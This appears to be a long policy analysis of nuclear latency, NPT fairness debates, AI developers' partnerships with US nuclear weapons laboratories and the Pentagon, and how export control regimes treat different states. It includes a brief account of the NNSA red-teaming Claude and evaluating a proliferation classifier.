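South Korea has a large nuclear power industry and excellent engineers but no enrichment or reprocessing plant. In 2004 it admitted that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without telling inspectors. President Lee Jae Myung said in June 2026 that "we cannot pursue nuclear armament ourselves" and warned of domino effects in the region, according to *South Korea should not give up on North's denuclearisation*, an Agence France-Presse report in Space War.

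On the same day, President Lee promised to follow through on agreements with Washington on nuclear-powered submarines and on revising the two countries' nuclear cooperation agreement (Edaily's *李대통령 "'핵잠' 등 결실 맺도록 최선"… 北 비핵화 목표 강조도* (2026)). The cooperation agreement limits enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, so a looser version could shorten the country's path to a bomb even if its government never broke a rule or wanted a weapon.

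In his latest statement on defense, on November 29, Lee argued that South Korea should regain wartime command of its forces from the United States, but he did not propose nuclear weapons. He said the country could defend itself, had the world's fifth-strongest military, and spent about 1.5 times North Korea's gross national product on defense each year (The Korea Times' *President reaffirms push to reclaim wartime OPCON from US* (2026)).

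Saudi Arabia is much further from a bomb. It has plenty of money but no enrichment plant or power reactors. Its energy minister signed nuclear cooperation and safeguards agreements with the United States in July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Saudi Arabia, USA sign nuclear agreements* (2026). The Saudi government says its aims are purely civilian. But Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman warned in 2018 that his country would acquire nuclear weapons if Iran did, and American intelligence concluded in September 2026 that Riyadh had not ruled them out. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, which argues against the agreement, reports both.

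The dispute over the deal is about latency. American administrations and members of Congress had debated for years whether Saudi Arabia should have to give up enrichment, according to Mondaq's *United States Opens A New Chapter In Civil Nuclear Cooperation*. The United Arab Emirates had accepted that condition in 2009. The Saudi agreement instead leaves a possible route to enrichment below 5%, and perhaps later to 20%, if Washington approves. An American official warned in October that enriching independently would violate the agreement and put cooperation at risk (Sada El-Balad's *واشنطن تحذر السعودية من تخصيب اليورانيوم المستقل وتهدد بوقف التعاون النووي*). With Washington's approval, Saudi Arabia could become a latent state lawfully and with American help.

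### Why resources are a poor yardstick

Anthropic's 2025 threshold counted help to "moderately resourced state programs". Lee's comparison of the two Koreas shows a problem with sorting states by resources. South Korea spends more on defense than North Korea's whole economy produces in a year, so it would rank far higher on any scale of money and staff, although North Korea has about 60 warheads and South Korea has none. A developer might therefore count North Korea's program, even while refusing to do business with it, but exclude a South Korean program because the country has too many resources.

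South Korea and Japan have no weapons program, so a threshold that counts only programs would not cover either country until its government started one. By then, a model's ordinary help with reactor physics, metallurgy or simulation may have been shortening the work for years. India was in a similar position between 1974 and 1998. Some Indian strategists called its policy "recessed deterrence", meaning that the country could build nuclear weapons without necessarily having a program to do so.

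A developer also can't judge the danger from the size of the gain alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model takes six months off the design and construction of a weapon in three countries:

- One could have the material in a month and the weapon in ten. With the model, it needs four months.
- Another needs four years to build an enrichment plant and ten months for the weapon. It still needs four years, because the plant is what holds it up.
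- The last has 60 warheads already. It gets its next design six months sooner and was armed throughout.

An uplift test would show a saving of six months in both cases. But if foreign governments need about half a year to notice a rush to build a bomb and respond, only the first country has gone from being stoppable to probably not being stoppable. Saving five months would have had the same effect there. Even a model that saved the second country all ten months of work on the weapon would not bring it any closer to a bomb.

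The first case may be rare. Lack of knowledge seldom keeps a government from building a bomb, and Japan's restraint has far more to do with its alliance with the United States and its own public opinion than with missing expertise. A language model also can't supply uranium. The argument is strongest for a state that has the material but is short of specialists. Iran may be one, since Israel killed more than a dozen of its nuclear scientists in June 2025. A model that could replace some of their expertise would probably matter more in Iran than in a fully staffed French laboratory.

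Anthropic's current threshold, on substituting for "scarce human expertise", would describe this case almost exactly, but it covers only chemical and biological weapons. To extend the idea to nuclear weapons, a developer would have to know how close each country is to a bomb and what that country lacks. The developer could still write the rule without naming any country but would have to study particular ones to apply it.

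### The charge of "nuclear apartheid"

Singh complained that the NPT makes an inequality between states permanent in the name of security. He argued that Western governments keep nuclear weapons because they believe deterrence works, so they should explain why it would not work for India too. Many countries without nuclear weapons, including Japan and South Korea, live under American protection. By his account, only Africa and southern Asia were outside any such arrangement. He called these different standards "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

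He thought the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 made matters worse by turning a temporary exception for five countries into a permanent one. India proposed that either everyone should disarm or everyone should have an equal right to security. He also denied that anyone could grant or withhold the status of a nuclear weapons state, which he called "an objective reality". Iranian hardliners now make part of the same case. Khatiri reports that the Paydari Front, an Iranian political faction, objected to the treaty's two tiers when it called for withdrawal in October 2026.

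Defenders of the NPT can reply that the list has a fixed date to keep other countries from earning recognition by testing, not to reward the five. If India's tests had put it on the list, every state able to build a bomb would have had one more reason to test, and countries that had given up the option would have felt cheated. Only seven years before those tests, South Africa had joined the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state after dismantling its six bombs. More armed states also mean more rivalries that could turn nuclear. Five states make ten pairs and nine make 36, although most of these pairs are not hostile. Graham and Shaw (1998) write that the treaty was extended in 1995 partly because of the belief that more nuclear-armed states would harm international security. Graham had led the American effort to secure the extension.

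The record gives this reply some support. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later there are nine. But American protection, American pressure and the cost of a program also kept countries from building the bomb. Of the nine, three built it despite the list, and Israel built it before the list existed.

Singh's argument has weaknesses. If every state's security interests are equal, then so are Pakistan's and Iran's, yet he condemned Chinese help to Pakistan as "a flagrant violation of the NPT", appealing to the rules he called discriminatory. An essay in Himal Southasian also disputed his case. It argued that India was safer in 1998 than it had been ten years before, and that the tests contradicted India's long-held doctrine that nuclear deterrence is "abhorrent".

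Iran made a similar charge in November 2026, when it accused Grossi's agency of a double standard over Israel. Grossi defended the present system, saying that Israel is not a party to the treaty and that there would be a double standard only if it were and the agency treated it differently from Iran. He is right about the agency's legal duties, but this doesn't answer Singh, who objected to the terms on which countries had to join.

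The charge of unfairness and the reply to it can both be right, because a list can be unfair and still slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The reply gives a developer reason to worry most about help that would create a tenth nuclear-armed state, whether an adversary such as Iran or an ally such as South Korea. But it does not give a developer reason to exempt the five recognized states from an uplift threshold.

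## What do AI developers do for their own government's weapons laboratories?

American scientists design nuclear warheads at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore and engineer most of the non-nuclear parts at Sandia. Since August 2025, researchers at all three laboratories have shared a classified supercomputer that runs an OpenAI model. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, mostly to keep people from using Claude models to build a nuclear bomb. The NNSA has said publicly that it wants AI to help it develop new weapons faster, but no public evidence yet links a commercial language model to the design of a particular warhead.

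Announcements tend to group four different activities under "national security":

- testing a model to see whether it gives away dangerous nuclear knowledge
- preventing proliferation, for example by detecting smuggled material
- maintaining warheads that already exist
- designing new warheads

Testing and nonproliferation work serve the same purpose as a weapons threshold. A model that speeds up weapons maintenance or design, however, gives uplift to a state weapons program, because those tasks are the program's work.

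### OpenAI at Los Alamos

OpenAI signed an agreement in January 2025 with the US national laboratories, where about 15,000 scientists work. It promised in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) to put o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Most of the uses it listed were civilian, such as treating disease and protecting the power grid. OpenAI also listed the laboratories' nuclear security program, which it described as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide. It promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its own researchers with security clearances.

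On that description, the nuclear part of the agreement is nonproliferation. But the same laboratories also maintain and design warheads, which OpenAI did not mention. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that its Venado supercomputer had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3 model. The laboratory planned to use Venado for "studying plutonium aging", among other things. Many American warheads contain plutonium made decades ago, and the United States has not exploded a warhead in a test since 1992, so scientists rely on experiments and simulations to learn how the metal changes, which is part of maintaining the warheads. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* also describes the research as being for the nuclear weapons stockpile.

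However, Los Alamos linked research on plutonium aging to the Venado computer, not specifically to o3. Physicists can run ordinary simulations on Venado without a language model. It is reasonable to infer that o3 helps them write code or interpret results, but neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has described a case.

A reporter who visited in January 2026 found the staff relaxed about the arrangement. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), moving the model to the classified network gave it access to some of the country's most sensitive scientific data on nuclear weapons. Bob Webster, the laboratory's deputy director of weapons, complained that outsiders "think we're building Skynet", the rogue AI of the *Terminator* films. His comment addresses the fear that an AI system might take control of weapons, but not how much uplift a model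 gives the people who design them.

The weakest inference about this partnership is that it extends to warhead design. Warhead designers work at the laboratories that share Venado, and OpenAI has not said whether its review of use cases excludes them.

### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Anthropic's partnership with the NNSA began with testing in April 2024. The agency's staff spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment, trying to get harmful help from it. A company can't easily do this alone, because much of what makes an answer about nuclear weapons dangerous is classified.

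The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish conversations about developing a weapon from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level it could share. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or benign.

The NNSA could not release secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, the NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

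These figures show what the test set looked like. If p is the share of harmful prompts, and the only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed, then

0.962 = 1 − 0.052 × p

and p is about 0.73. Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were therefore harmful, whereas real conversations of this kind are rare. With about 300 prompts, only 80 or so would have been benign, and finding no false alarms among 80 is statistically compatible with a true rate of almost 4%.

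Even a much lower false-positive rate would matter. If, to use invented numbers, one conversation in 10,000 is concerning and the classifier wrongly flags one benign conversation in 1,000, it would raise about ten false alarms for every real one. In use, Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. Another system, which summarizes flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also correctly flagged conversations by Anthropic's own red teamers, who had not been told it was running.

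The classifier is actor-neutral in that it sorts conversations by their content, whichever state the user belongs to, even though one nuclear-armed government helped choose the warning signs. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) contrasts a scientist asking about reactors with a spy seeking weapons secrets, but a French warhead designer who asked the spy's questions should set off the classifier too.

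Axios also reports that Anthropic and the NNSA had been looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments. The partnership therefore aimed both to keep weapons knowledge from the public and to bring Claude to people with security clearances. Its work on testing and nonproliferation is well documented. Help with American warheads is only a weak inference, since plenty of top secret work has nothing to do with them.

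### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department, the NNSA's parent, to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and data in one AI platform, called the Genesis Mission. A week later NNSA (2025) asked AI developers, cloud companies and universities how they could contribute. Its stated aims were "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" and improving nonproliferation. A company that replied should have known that weapons development was part of the purpose.

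Anthropic's and OpenAI's announcements about their work with the U.S. Department of Energy focus on civilian science. The department signed agreements with 24 organizations in December 2025 (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). Anthropic's partnership covers energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity, and could affect all 17 national laboratories. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) mentions fusion energy and leaves specific projects to later agreements.

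In July 2026 OpenAI promised $4 million worth of access to its coding tool for about 2,000 Genesis researchers, and $3 million in support for two research campaigns, neither of which is weapons work. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), one campaign would look for better superconductors and the other would study which scientific problems AI can already advance.

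The department's own plans are more military. In February 2026 it published 26 challenges for Genesis (American Nuclear Society, *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*, 2026). Seven of them focus on nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Three of the seven would help protect against nuclear threats by spotting signs of proliferation, tracing the origin of recovered nuclear material, and speeding up the response to a radiological emergency. The other four would serve the arsenal by digitizing records of old weapons tests, getting more out of experiments, speeding up safety paperwork and production, and linking warhead designers more closely with the people who build the warheads.

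The clearest documented case of AI for new weapons is the challenge on linking design and production in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*. The department hopes to deliver new weapons systems "in a fraction of the traditional time and cost", largely by using surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slow physics simulations, and digital copies of production lines. The document mentions large language models by name in the challenge on safety paperwork, so a chatbot company's product may be used more for that paperwork than for weapons physics. However, the design challenge also calls for AI agents, which usually run on language models.

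The four activities are hard to separate, as the test archive shows. The department wants the records for "research, design, and production" and also expects them to help verify treaties. A physicist can use the digitized results of an old explosion to check an aging warhead or validate a new one.

In June 2026 the NNSA presented a flight test vehicle called Aires Tide, the first product of Genesis. The 11-foot cone measures the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. Engineers used AI to design its internal structure and to help it withstand heat and stress. NNSA (2026) claims that the vehicle took a seventh of the usual time, while Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* gives five months instead of about two years, which is closer to a fifth. Sandia built it as a demonstration, not for production,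 but says it points to a future in which designers create new weapons systems far faster and more cheaply.

Neither agency names an AI developer. Engineers used Venado, so OpenAI's model may have contributed, but engineers usually optimize shapes with specialized software. In written answers reported by The Washington Times (2025), an NNSA nominee said the agency uses AI to maintain and modernize every current warhead. He was describing supercomputers and machine learning in general, so his answers don't establish that a developer's model was used either.

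Amazon has a firmer connection to weapons design. NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had set up a cloud with Amazon Web Services for Secret/Restricted Data, the legal category that includes secret information about nuclear weapons. The cloud lets the agencies that design weapons and those that produce them share tools, and it will host the NNSA's first Genesis work. Amazon supplies the computing environment, and the announcement doesn't mention any Amazon AI models. The cloud serves expert weapons designers, although Amazon's own weapons threshold counts only help to non-experts.

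| Partnership | Documented | Only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the NNSA, from April 2024 | Testing Claude for nuclear risk; a classifier to prevent proliferation | Help with warheads on classified networks |
| OpenAI and the three weapons laboratories, from January 2025 | A model on a classified computer that also serves warhead maintenance | That the model itself helps to maintain or design warheads |
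| OpenAI and Anthropic in the Genesis Mission, from December 2025 | Civilian science and general access to models | Help with the challenges on the arsenal |
| Amazon and the NNSA, June 2026 | A cloud for agencies that design and produce weapons | Use of Amazon's AI models in that work |

Civilian projects may help weapons work indirectly. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the two laboratories lead 13 Genesis projects on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore, argues that even basic science at that laboratory can strengthen the staff, facilities and computer models it uses for weapons. The group points out that nuclear weapons activities make up roughly 89% of Livermore's requested budget for 2027. The argument is plausible, but a budget share does not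 show what any one project is for, and the same reasoning would make almost any help to Livermore count as help with weapons.

### The Pentagon contracts

The Department of Defense operates nuclear weapons but leaves warhead design to the NNSA, so its AI contracts are evidence about military use more than about the laboratories. In July 2025 it awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). The news site The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies had agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting" and to exchange information with the military.

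One document, an updated OpenAI contract labeled P00003, includes a clause requesting a version of the technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that it rejected the clause and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, none of the documents was marked as a draft, and a separate document shows that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 on February 6, 2026. A government lawyer confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

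The papers show that the Pentagon wanted the clause, but not that OpenAI accepted it. The request matters for uplift because refusals are one of the main protections a developer adds when a model becomes dangerous. An expert using a version that rarely refuses could get more help than the public gets from its version, even if both versions contain the same knowledge.

The companies then moved onto classified networks. According to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), Claude was the only model available on the systems the military uses for its most sensitive work, including weapons development, until xAI agreed to supply Grok in February 2026. This does not show that anyone used Claude to develop a weapon. In April, Google amended its Pentagon contract to cover classified work (Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified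 Military Work* (2026)).

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, complains that the department released no meaningful information about the limits in these agreements. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders can't tell whether any of them excludes work on nuclear weapons.

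### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic is missing from that list because its negotiations with the Pentagon collapsed in late February 2026. The Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic said it would challenge the designation in court, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*.

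Neither exception concerned the design or maintenance of nuclear weapons. The dispute did touch on their use, since Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use weapons, "nuclear or conventional", without human involvement. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) also describes an argument over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a nuclear missile headed for the United States. But a company can object to AI launching a warhead without objecting to people using AI to design one, so the dispute doesn't show what Anthropic thinks about weapons design.

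The order also affected the partnership that produced the nuclear classifier, the work that critics of nuclear weapons would be least likely to oppose. Agencies had six months to stop using Anthropic's technology. The partnership was with an agency of the Energy Department, which told Salem that it was reviewing all its contracts with the company.

### What usage policies allow governments

Developers' public rules are stricter than the terms they offer governments. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024 but kept a ban on developing weapons. In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions that allowed selected government agencies to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis, but it kept its ban on designing weapons. Google's AI principles included a pledge not to build AI for weapons until the company dropped it in February 2025.

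The later Pentagon agreements are based on what the law permits. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but negotiated the right to build technical safeguards and to keep its models on cloud networks rather than on devices such as autonomous weapons. Google's deal allows "any lawful government purpose" (Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). Under the contract, Google's system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. However, Google must adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, and it cannot veto lawful operational decisions (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*).

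A contract for all lawful purposes, like California's exemption for lawful federal activity, excludes biological and chemical weapons but allows new nuclear warheads unless another clause prohibits them. OpenAI's public ban would apply to a private engineer who asked for help with a warhead. A government designer working under an "all lawful purposes" contract could have a legitimate claim to the same help, though it is unclear whether the laboratories' separate agreement with OpenAI has comparable terms.

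### Britain, France and China

The United States publishes far more about these partnerships than other nuclear-weapon states do. The closest French case is a framework agreement with Mistral, the country's leading AI developer, which the armed forces ministry announced in January 2026. The agreement makes Mistral's models available to the armed forces and several public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA). The CEA's military division designs France's warheads, but most of the CEA does civilian research, so any use of the models by warhead designers is an inference.

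The British government signed general cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind during 2025. The agreements mainly cover public services, science and AI security, and contain no sign of work for the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs British warheads. The secretive China Academy of Engineering Physics designs China's warheads. Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download, so the academy could use one without signing a contract or telling the developer.

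### The charge of a double standard

Companies defend this work both as a duty to the country and as a way to reduce danger. OpenAI called it "critical" to support the laboratories' nuclear security program as part of its commitment to national security. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that access to its commercial models on standard terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Anthropic argued that its classifier combined the government's knowledge of weapons with the industry's technical skill.

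Most published criticism is about speed and secrecy. Tri-Valley CAREs worries that AI will let the laboratories modernize weapons faster while public oversight remains slow and limited, and that a mistaken AI summary of a safety rule could endanger workers. A stronger criticism is that developers apply a double standard. On this view, a developer that calls foreign weapons programs a catastrophic danger should not help its own government's program, and if it does, its thresholds protect American power as much as they protect the public.

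The charge is weak when applied to testing AI models and to nonproliferation work. When the NNSA checks whether Claude reveals weapons secrets, people in every country benefit, except those seeking the secrets. Maintenance is harder to judge because it has both benefits and risks. Safer warheads are in everyone's interest, and a government that understands how plutonium ages has less reason to resume explosive tests, but that knowledge also lets it keep its arsenal usable for longer.

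Developers defend helping with new warhead designs in two main ways. One is that the United States already has thousands of warheads, so a better one adds less danger than a first bomb would in another country. This assumes that rivals won't respond to faster American development by speeding up their own. The other is that an elected government is answerable for what it does with the weapons. That argument would also justify helping British and French designers. Secret contracts weaken it, because voters can't hold a government to terms they have never seen.

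The companies' work for the laboratories mostly doesn't contradict their thresholds as worded, because Amazon's threshold leaves out experts and Anthropic's current weapons thresholds leave out nuclear weapons. Even Anthropic's 2025 threshold on state programs probably did not cover a laboratory as well funded as Los Alamos. But none of the companies has explained why help to an American warhead designer should count differently from the same help to an Indian one. OpenAI is in the best position to start, since it promised to review each use at the laboratories and could say whether it has ever turned down a request to help design a new warhead.

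## How do export control regimes decide which states to deny?

Supplier governments have agreed on lists of items that could help someone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, but the lists don't name countries. Each government decides which buyers to refuse, and its decision depends heavily on the buyer's country. India has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet in 2008 suppliers agreed to let it buy civilian reactors and fuel. They have not done the same for Pakistan or Israel.

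### Shared lists and separate decisions

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments, including all five recognized nuclear-weapon states. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) reproduces the group's own account of its rules. The group's Trigger List covers items designed for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and selling one triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the buyer's country. A separate dual-use list covers items that also have ordinary industrial uses.

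The Australia Group does similar work for chemical and biological weapons. Australia proposed it in 1985, after Iraq had made chemical weapons with ingredients from foreign companies and used them against Iran. Its members are 42 countries and the European Union, according to the chair's statement from the Australia Group (2024). The group controls over 60 chemical ingredients, according to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*. It also lists pathogens, toxins and equipment.

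The two groups work in much the same way:

- They make decisions by consensus, so any member can block a change to the lists or the admission of a new member.
- Each government issues or refuses licenses under its own law. Neither group votes on a sale, and neither group's rules are legally binding.
- Members tell one another when they refuse a sale. Another member is then supposed to consult the government that refused before it approves essentially the same sale, so that a buyer can't simply try the next supplier.
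- Under "catch-all" rules, a government can require a license for an item on no list if the item may be meant for a weapons program. The nuclear group adopted its rule in 2004.

Export control lists apply to every buyer, which fits the Nuclear Suppliers Group's stated commitment to "maintaining the neutrality of export controls", but licensing decisions depend on the receiving state. A fermenter of a certain size, for example, is on the Australia Group's list whoever wants to buy it. Under the group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), officials deciding on a license weigh the "capabilities and objectives" of the receiving state's chemical and biological activities. They may also speed up licenses for countries they judge to have "consistently excellent" nonproliferation records. The guidelines describe each decision as the government's "sole and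 sovereign judgment".

Admission to an export control regime can also depend on which treaties a country has joined. According to a WTO publication, the Australia Group expects new members to belong to both the Biological and the Chemical Weapons Conventions, which currently rules out Israel. The Nuclear Suppliers Group treats NPT membership as a factor to consider, and accepts a regional nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty or an equivalent agreement in its place.

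### India's test and India's exemption

India's 1974 nuclear test led to the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which India has not joined. The plutonium for the test came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. In 1975, seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, met in London to tighten their export terms. The group's account refers to India only as "a non-nuclear-weapon State".

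The first guidelines, published in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) document *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), required safeguards only on what a country imported. A buyer could therefore run an imported reactor under inspection while making plutonium for bombs in an uninspected one. In 1992 the suppliers closed this gap by requiring non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear facilities before buying any significant item on the Trigger List.

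The condition that a buyer open all its nuclear sites to inspectors applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states. France can import a reactor without opening its warhead plants, but India could not, because suppliers count it as a non-nuclear-weapon state even though it has nuclear weapons. Russia still agreed to build two reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, arguing that its 1988 contract predated the condition.

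In July 2005 the United States and India said they wanted to resume civilian nuclear trade, and Washington asked the other suppliers for an exception. India offered to separate its civilian and military facilities, place the civilian ones under safeguards, follow the group's export rules and continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted until September 2008, when the group agreed that members could sell to India's safeguarded civilian facilities. Members report these sales to one another and can call a meeting if something goes wrong, such as another Indian test, but the exemption does not lapse automatically.

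Critics objected that the exemption could help India's weapons program indirectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country mines 400 tons of uranium a year and its power reactors use 300, which leaves 100 for weapons. If it imports 300 tons for the reactors, it can use all 400 tons of its own for weapons, even though none of the imported uranium enters a bomb. India's arsenal has grown since 2008, but that alone doesn't prove that imports caused the growth, because Pakistan's arsenal has also grown without an exemption.

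Supporters replied that inspectors would see more of India's reactors than before, and that India had a good record of not exporting bomb technology. Both points are fair, but the exemption rewarded India, which is outside the treaty, for conduct that treaty members had promised from the start. The exemption also apparently doesn't cover enrichment or reprocessing technology. Under the group's guidelines, reproduced by the Turkish research center EDAM (2012), suppliers should not sell that technology to any country outside the NPT, and the 2008 exemption requires sales to India to meet the group's other rules "as revised".

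India then applied to join the group, which had been formed in response to India's own nuclear test. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that members have rejected India and Pakistan each time because neither belongs to the NPT. China has been the most prominent opponent of India's application, and has argued for a common rule for all countries outside the treaty rather than another exception for a single country.

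India had less trouble with the Australia Group, which it joined on January 19, 2018. It already belonged to both treaties the group supports and had destroyed its chemical weapons. The United States soon removed a license requirement for exporting many chemical and biological items to India, according to Goetz, a trade specialist at the law firm Crowell & Moring. India now takes part in the group's decisions, though Indian officials had long criticized such groups for denying technology to developing countries.

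### China's reactors in Pakistan

Pakistan wanted the same exemption as India and never received it. Instead it bought reactors from China, which had begun building at Chashma, in Punjab, in the 1990s. When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, other members accepted that it would finish a second reactor there under an existing contract. China later agreed to build two more at Chashma and two much larger ones near Karachi. China said that an agreement made before it joined the group also covered the later Chashma reactors.

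The United States disagreed, because China had not mentioned those reactors when it joined. But the group decides by consensus, so it couldn't condemn the sales without China's consent. China defended the trade as peaceful and pointed out that the reactors were under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. But the 1992 condition requires safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, and Pakistan makes plutonium and enriched uranium outside safeguards.

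China's argument about old contracts resembles Russia's over Kudankulam. The American objection would have been stronger if the United States had not just persuaded the group to waive the same condition for India. But India's exemption was negotiated openly and came with published commitments, while China relied on a private contract that other members could not check. Pakistan's record also counted against it, because the network of its leading enrichment scientist, A. Q. Khan, had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

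### How American law turns this into lists of countries

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The regulations combine destination-based controls, which depend on the country receiving the item, with end-use controls, which depend on what the recipient will do with it.

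The country groups are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. One group consists of Australia Group members. Another, for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, leaves out China, Russia and Belarus although all three are members, so the United States does not rely on membership alone. Three other groups list countries that raise nuclear, chemical and biological, or missile concerns. India was in all three until the bureau's *Revisions to U.S. Export and Reexport Controls* removed it and declared support for Indian membership in the four main export control regimes. Israel, a close American partner, is still in all three, as is Pakistan.

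Part 744 of the regulations covers end uses, and its rule on chemical and biological weapons applies to every country. An exporter needs a license for any item, however ordinary, if the exporter knows that it will go into such weapons "in or by any country or destination, worldwide", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*. Officials must refuse the license if the export would make a "material contribution" to the weapon. This test closely resembles an uplift threshold, and it treats a British program the same as a North Korean one. The rule covered only certain countries until the Bureau's *Amendments Affecting the Country Scope of the Chemical/Biological End-User/End-Use Controls* (2005) extended it worldwide.

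The nuclear rule instead lists the countries that are exempt. eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* requires a license for items that will go into nuclear explosives, unless they are bound for one of the 22 countries in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 744*. The list includes Britain and France but not Russia and China, which are also nuclear-weapon states. The other 20 countries are non-nuclear-weapon states such as Germany and Japan. The list reflects trust and alliance more than status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is also old, and it omits South Korea and Poland, both American allies.

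Because of the exemption, an American company that knew its ordinary pumps would go to a French warhead plant would need no license under this rule, but would need one if the plant were Indian. The exemption does not make it legal to sell France a warhead, because stricter laws cover weapons and nuclear secrets.

The Energy Department's Part 810 regulation matters most for AI because it controls knowledge, in the form of technology and assistance. It applies to non-public information about civilian reactors, fuel and related facilities. A company can share this information with "generally authorized" destinations without asking first, but needs specific permission to share it anywhere else. The list had 50 destinations after the Philippines and Singapore joined in November 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department expands list of Part 810 "generally authorized destinations"*.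 Thailand joined in May 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 'Generally Authorized' Destination List* (2026).

The legal test is openly based on US interests. An activity must be "not harmful, adverse, or hostile to the interest of the United States". According to Morgan Lewis' *Expected Changes to Generally Authorized Countries in 10 CFR Part 810* (2022), a country qualifies for general authorization only if it has a nuclear cooperation agreement with Washington and raises no other policy or security concerns. China, Russia and India have all had such agreements, but none of them is on the list of qualifying countries in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 810*, and neither are Pakistan and Israel.

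### One fermenter, three destinations

A fermenter, a tank for growing microorganisms, can be used to make vaccines or biological weapons. If an American company wants to export one large enough to be on the control list, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742* requires a license unless it is going to an Australia Group country.

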